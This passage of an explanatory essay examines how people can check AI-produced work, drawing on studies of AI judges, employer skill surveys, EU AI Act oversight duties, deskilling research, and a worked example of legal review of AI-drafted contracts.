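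The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of the pairs. Other researchers would have agreed on an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%. The 60% may be partly luck, because Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the best would have reached about 60% roughly half the time. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which suggests it wasn't just guessing.

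Some of the failures had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated confidence by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. A non-expert could notice the order effect by asking twice with the order reversed, but would have to know what makes a proposal good to notice the second fault.

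*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These models are among the strongest available at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Skill at such tasks apparently doesn't guarantee good judgment of research plans.

It is less clear how good the researchers' judgment was. Before the discussions, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, or 77% when Baig and colleagues counted only confident verdicts and large differences in score. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones work. Feedback in research is also slow and unclear, so experience does less to make experts reliable. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that about ten minutes per proposal was too little for the researchers to form a considered opinion,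 and that the models couldn't assess the proposals properly without searching the web.

Agreement between AI judges and experts varied by subject and model, so a firm has to test an AI judge on the kind of work it will judge. To measure the share of bad liability clauses the judge catches to within about 10 percentage points, the firm would need about 100 clauses that a lawyer has confirmed are bad, and as many good ones to measure false alarms. When the developer releases a new model, the firm can reuse the clauses if the law hasn't changed and they weren't in the model's training data.

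### Who has to know what, and how often

These checks differ in how often someone has to use the knowledge that they still require.

| Check | What someone still has to know | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Whether the formal statement means what people intend | Once for each statement |
| Software tests | What the program should do and where it might break | When the firm writes or changes the requirements |
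| Partitioned supervision | Each specialist's own field | For every question |
| Comprehension audit | The work itself, for both the team and the auditor | For every piece of work in the sample |
| AI judge | What a good answer contains and how well the judge recognises one | For each kind of work and each new judge |

Only the first of these checks lets people do most of the work without subject knowledge. Once people have agreed on a formal statement, they can check a proof of any length without understanding it. Tests do something similar for the cases they cover. The other three spread the knowledge over more people, test whether it is there, or copy it imperfectly into an AI.

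A written checklist still relies on an expert's knowledge, but it can save a lot of the expert's time. A lawyer could write a list of rules for the firm's contracts, including one that every liability cap must exclude deliberate wrongdoing. The manager could then notice that the AI's draft lacks this exclusion by comparing the clause with the list. If the list takes the lawyer ten hours to write and a full review takes half an hour, the list saves the lawyer time once the firm has used it on more than twenty contracts.

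The list would catch only the flaws that the lawyer foresaw, and an unusual deal may contain others. If the list also described which deals count as unusual, the manager could send those to the lawyer. The manager couldn't tell from the list that the courts had changed a rule, so the firm would still need someone who keeps up with changes in the law.

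## Workforce plans and laws that rely on human review

Someone who knows the law has to write the manager's checklist and keep it up to date. Yet many employers now say they need staff with good judgment more than staff with technical skill, because AI will do the technical work and people will check it. The EU's AI Act also requires people to check some AI systems.

### What employers ask for

IBM (2026) surveyed 1,500 heads of human resources and 8,800 employees worldwide between April and June 2026. Of the human resources heads, 71% said workers most need the ability to supervise AI, check its output and overrule it. IBM contrasts this with the 29% of employees who ranked judgment as important, but the two figures describe different skills. The groups were much closer on critical thinking and problem framing, which 57% of the human resources heads and 49% of the employees counted among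 the most important skills.

The survey asked what people value, so its results are not evidence of how well anyone oversees AI. IBM also has a stake in how employers see the subject, because it sells AI and advice on adopting it.

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* also ranks a general skill, analytical thinking, first. About seven in ten of the large employers surveyed called it essential. But AI and big data top the report's list of fastest-growing skills, so the report doesn't suggest that employers should stop looking for technical knowledge.

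Employers have sensible reasons to value general skills. Technical knowledge goes out of date, and employers in the Forum's survey expected 39% of workers' core skills to change by 2030. AI also supplies much of this knowledge for almost nothing, so a firm gains less by hiring someone for that knowledge alone. Good judgment about which goals a firm should pursue, or which risks are worth taking, is scarcer and remains useful when people's tasks change.

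These reasons apply to some kinds of knowledge more than others. A programmer's knowledge of one software library may be useless in five years, while a rule that courts have applied for decades may well outlast the sales manager's career. Where knowledge dates quickly, reviewers have to keep learning, so they need more training rather than less. Knowledge that is easy to get from an AI is also least useful for catching that AI's own errors.

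Some employers want critical thinking in addition to subject knowledge, and others may hope to substitute it for subject knowledge. The IBM executive Justina Nixon-Saintil told Fortune (2025) that what matters most now is "understanding the work enough to make the right judgment calls", not technical skills. This plan adds critical thinking to subject knowledge, because understanding the work that well requires subject knowledge and Fortune describes technical skills as a baseline requirement.

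A plan is harder to classify by the people a firm hires. According to an IBM article, the IT consulting firm Cognizant is recruiting more graduates from the liberal arts and other non-technical subjects. The firm is relying on reasoning alone if a philosophy graduate approves AI-written code in the first month, but it has added technical knowledge to a good general education if the graduate first works with engineers for two years. A course in critical thinking wouldn't replace those two years, since such courses have modest effects even on tests of critical thinking, and the technologists at IG wrote weaker articles than the writers did with the same AI.

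### Confidence and the habit of checking

People also have to bother to check. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Respondents described 936 tasks they had done with AI and said they had thought critically in about 60% of them. For each task, they also rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the AI, in their ability to do the task without it, and in their ability to evaluate its output.

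For each extra point of confidence in the AI, the odds that someone reported thinking critically were about half as high, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in doing the task oneself and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output, though the evidence for these two links was weaker.

Participants also explained why they hadn't checked the AI's work, or had struggled to. Eighty-three mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, and 44 mentioned a lack of time. One sales representative had a daily quota to meet and little time to think about what the AI had written. Eleven said that checking wasn't their job, including a marketer who left it to another part of the team. Fifty-eight had trouble inspecting the answers, for example because they didn't know enough about the subject, and 72 had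 trouble improving them. Telling staff to think harder might help those who trusted the AI too readily, but not those who lacked the knowledge to judge its answers.

Because participants described their own behaviour, the survey can't show whether their checking caught any errors. Lee and colleagues found that some participants confused putting in less effort with thinking less critically. Reported confidence doesn't establish competence either, since a manager who overestimates their legal knowledge might report both high confidence and careful thought. Checking less may also be the right choice when the AI is very accurate, because a weak reviewer can easily do worse than the deference baseline.

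The direction of causation is also uncertain. People may check less because they trust the AI, or they may trust it less because they checked and found mistakes. Lee and colleagues suggest that building workers' expertise might improve their critical thinking, but say that their data don't establish causation. If they are right, a firm that stops developing its workers' subject knowledge could leave them less inclined to check the AI's work, as well as less able to.

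### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act is stricter than many workforce plans because it requires overseers to be competent. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

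The article doesn't define the necessary competence. A bank could take it to mean knowing how its credit-scoring system works, or knowing enough about lending to notice a bad score. Someone who knows how the system works could still miss most of the errors a loan officer would catch.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, including stopping the system with a button or something similar. Some systems identify people remotely, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a photograph. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from these systems until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

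Suppose each of the two people wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, only 4% of false matches get past both. If the second person sees the first one's verdict and always follows it, 20% get past, so the word "separately" is essential. The rule also causes more true matches to be rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, independent checks will reject 19% of them.

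These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Even then, the rules won't cover the sales manager, because drafting commercial contracts isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubts that such rules work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do the oversight these policies call for. Worse, the promise of human review can make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes to the reviewer. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show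 evidence that its planned oversight works, then submit the justification and evidence to public review.

The competence requirement partly answers Green's criticism, since it rules out assigning the job to just anyone. But an organisation could satisfy it with certificates and training records without ever finding out whether its overseers catch errors. To get the evidence Green asks for, it could plant known errors among the outputs they review. An overseer who catches 16 of 40 planted errors has a catch rate of about 40%, give or take 15 percentage points. The organisation would also have to count how many sound outputs the overseer rejects.

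Giving reviewers the authority to override AI may be as hard as giving them the competence to judge it. In IBM's survey, 43% of employees said the blame falls on them when something goes wrong with AI, and 41% of human resources chiefs believed that employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding it. Where the human resources chief shared responsibility for choosing which decisions stay with people, 76% of employees felt safe questioning the AI, compared with 43% where human resources had only an advisory role. Companies that share this responsibility may differ in other ways, so giving human resources chiefs the same role elsewhere might not produce the same gain.

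### Learning a subject with AI

Lawyers learn to check contracts partly by drafting them, so even a firm that has its lawyers check AI-drafted contracts would take away some of the practice they need. Lee and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which pointed out that automation leaves people the difficult cases while taking away the routine practice that prepared them for those cases.

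In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when an AI helps them. They gave 52 experienced Python programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Then everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

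The group with AI scored 0.74 standard deviations lower on the quiz, so its average member did worse than about 77% of the other group if scores followed a bell curve. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. People with AI were not significantly faster.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. People without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that the people without AI learned how Trio works by fixing these errors.

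How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
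| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The lowest scores came from people who relied on the AI to check their work. This is a concern for firms that expect staff to learn a subject by reviewing drafts with an AI's help. But the groups were tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio.

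The experiment took about an hour, and no participant's job depended on learning Trio. Participants also didn't have to review an AI's work in the quiz. Other experiments have had differing results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people who solved mathematics or reading problems. After 10 to 15 minutes with AI, they did worse once it was removed and gave up more easily.

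*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews this research, also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on later unaided tests by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. Call-centre workers also seem to have learned from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that workers who had used an AI assistant kept some of their improvement when the system went down.

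In several of these experiments, people who asked the AI for explanations did better afterwards than people who asked it for answers. The participants chose what to ask, so the explanations may not have caused the difference. Still, the results give firms a reason to set aside time for explanations, because a trainee with a daily quota will probably just ask for answers.

### Whether experts lose their skill

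People may lose a skill if they stop practising it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after, 1,443 in all. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or about one fewer patient with a detected adenoma for every 17 examined.

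The study was not randomised, and other changes could explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticisms: the patients seen before and after the AI arrived differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and doctors found about as many advanced growths as before. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled after the AI's introduction, so the doctors may have been overworked.

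A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
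|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement while using AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no lasting change in this group.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, its results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, or a rise to about 31%.

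Both studies measured how well doctors find growths themselves, not how well they catch an AI's mistakes. But they suggest that a firm could notice its experts' decline if it kept testing them without AI. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that this kind of loss is the easiest to see because the person's earlier results show what they could once do. It also argues that the remedy, in principle, is to bring back the missing practice. A trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier results to compare with and no lost skill to recover.

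### Where the next experts come from

Beginners can only become experts if someone hires them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown.

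The researchers suggest that AI replaces knowledge people get from books more easily than knowledge they get from experience. AI may not explain the whole fall, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. The researchers did try to account for changes affecting entire firms. Some companies, however, are expanding entry-level hiring and redesigning these jobs around overseeing AI, according to the IBM article.

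A shortage of experts could take years to appear. Suppose lawyers train for five years and then work for 25, their ages are evenly spread, and the profession hires nobody for ten years. For the first five years, the number of qualified lawyers stays the same, because existing trainees replace those who retire. By the tenth year, it has fallen to 80% of its old level. If hiring then returns to normal, the number keeps falling to 60% over the five years before the new recruits qualify. It stays there for another 15 years unless the profession hires more people than before.

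This might not matter if AI reduced the need for lawyers just as quickly. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that automation's effect on a job depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the simpler tasks, the remaining work takes more expertise, so fewer people can do the job and their pay tends to rise. Pay tends to fall when automation removes the expert tasks, because more people can then do the job. They found both patterns in four decades of American data. Computers took over the simpler parts of accounting clerks' work, and the number of these clerks fell while their pay rose. Inventory clerks lost the more demanding parts of their work and became more numerous but worse paid.

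A plan to replace the lawyer with the sales manager assumes that AI removes the expert part of contract work. But as long as somebody has to find flaws like the missing exception for deliberate wrongdoing, the hardest part remains. AI has then removed the simpler drafting, which makes lawyers who can review contracts more valuable but also takes away much of the work that junior lawyers used to learn from.

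### Who reviews, what they escalate and how they keep learning

A firm can split the review of a contract between a manager and a lawyer. The manager can check the price, the delivery dates and what the customer agreed to, and the lawyer can check the clauses whose effect depends on the law. The firm then has to budget for the lawyer's time. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites research in which AI increased the review burden disproportionately for experts. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), a study of software teams, found that when teams lacked other safeguards, extra review and late discovery of defects often cancelled out the time saved.

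Suppose the lawyer used to draft 20 contracts a month at three hours each, for a total of 60 hours. With AI, the sales team produces 60 drafts a month, and the lawyer spends half an hour reviewing each one, for a total of 30 hours. The firm has tripled its output and halved the lawyer's hours, but if it dismissed the lawyer, it would lack the 30 hours of legal review it still needs each month.

If the lawyer can't read everything, the firm has to decide what to escalate. Deloitte advises companies to build override rights and escalation paths into the systems that staff and AI use. Escalation shouldn't depend only on the manager's doubts, because the manager had none about the liability clause. A lawyer can choose triggers that anyone can apply, such as a contract above a certain value, a customer in a new country, or any liability clause that differs from the firm's standard wording.

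The lawyer should also read a random sample of the contracts that set off no trigger. If a sample of 60 contains no serious flaws, the firm can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rest have one. If the sample contains flaws, the lawyer can add triggers that would have caught them.

Both the manager and junior lawyers could learn from these reviews if the lawyer explained each correction. A junior lawyer could also draft some clauses before seeing the AI's version and then compare the two, which would provide both drafting practice and an independent opinion. If drafting takes four hours without AI and two with it, doing one contract in ten without AI raises the average to 2.2 hours, so the firm keeps 90% of the time savings. None of these studies establishes how much practice is enough, so the firm would have to find out by occasionally testing its reviewers, without AI, on contracts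 with known flaws.
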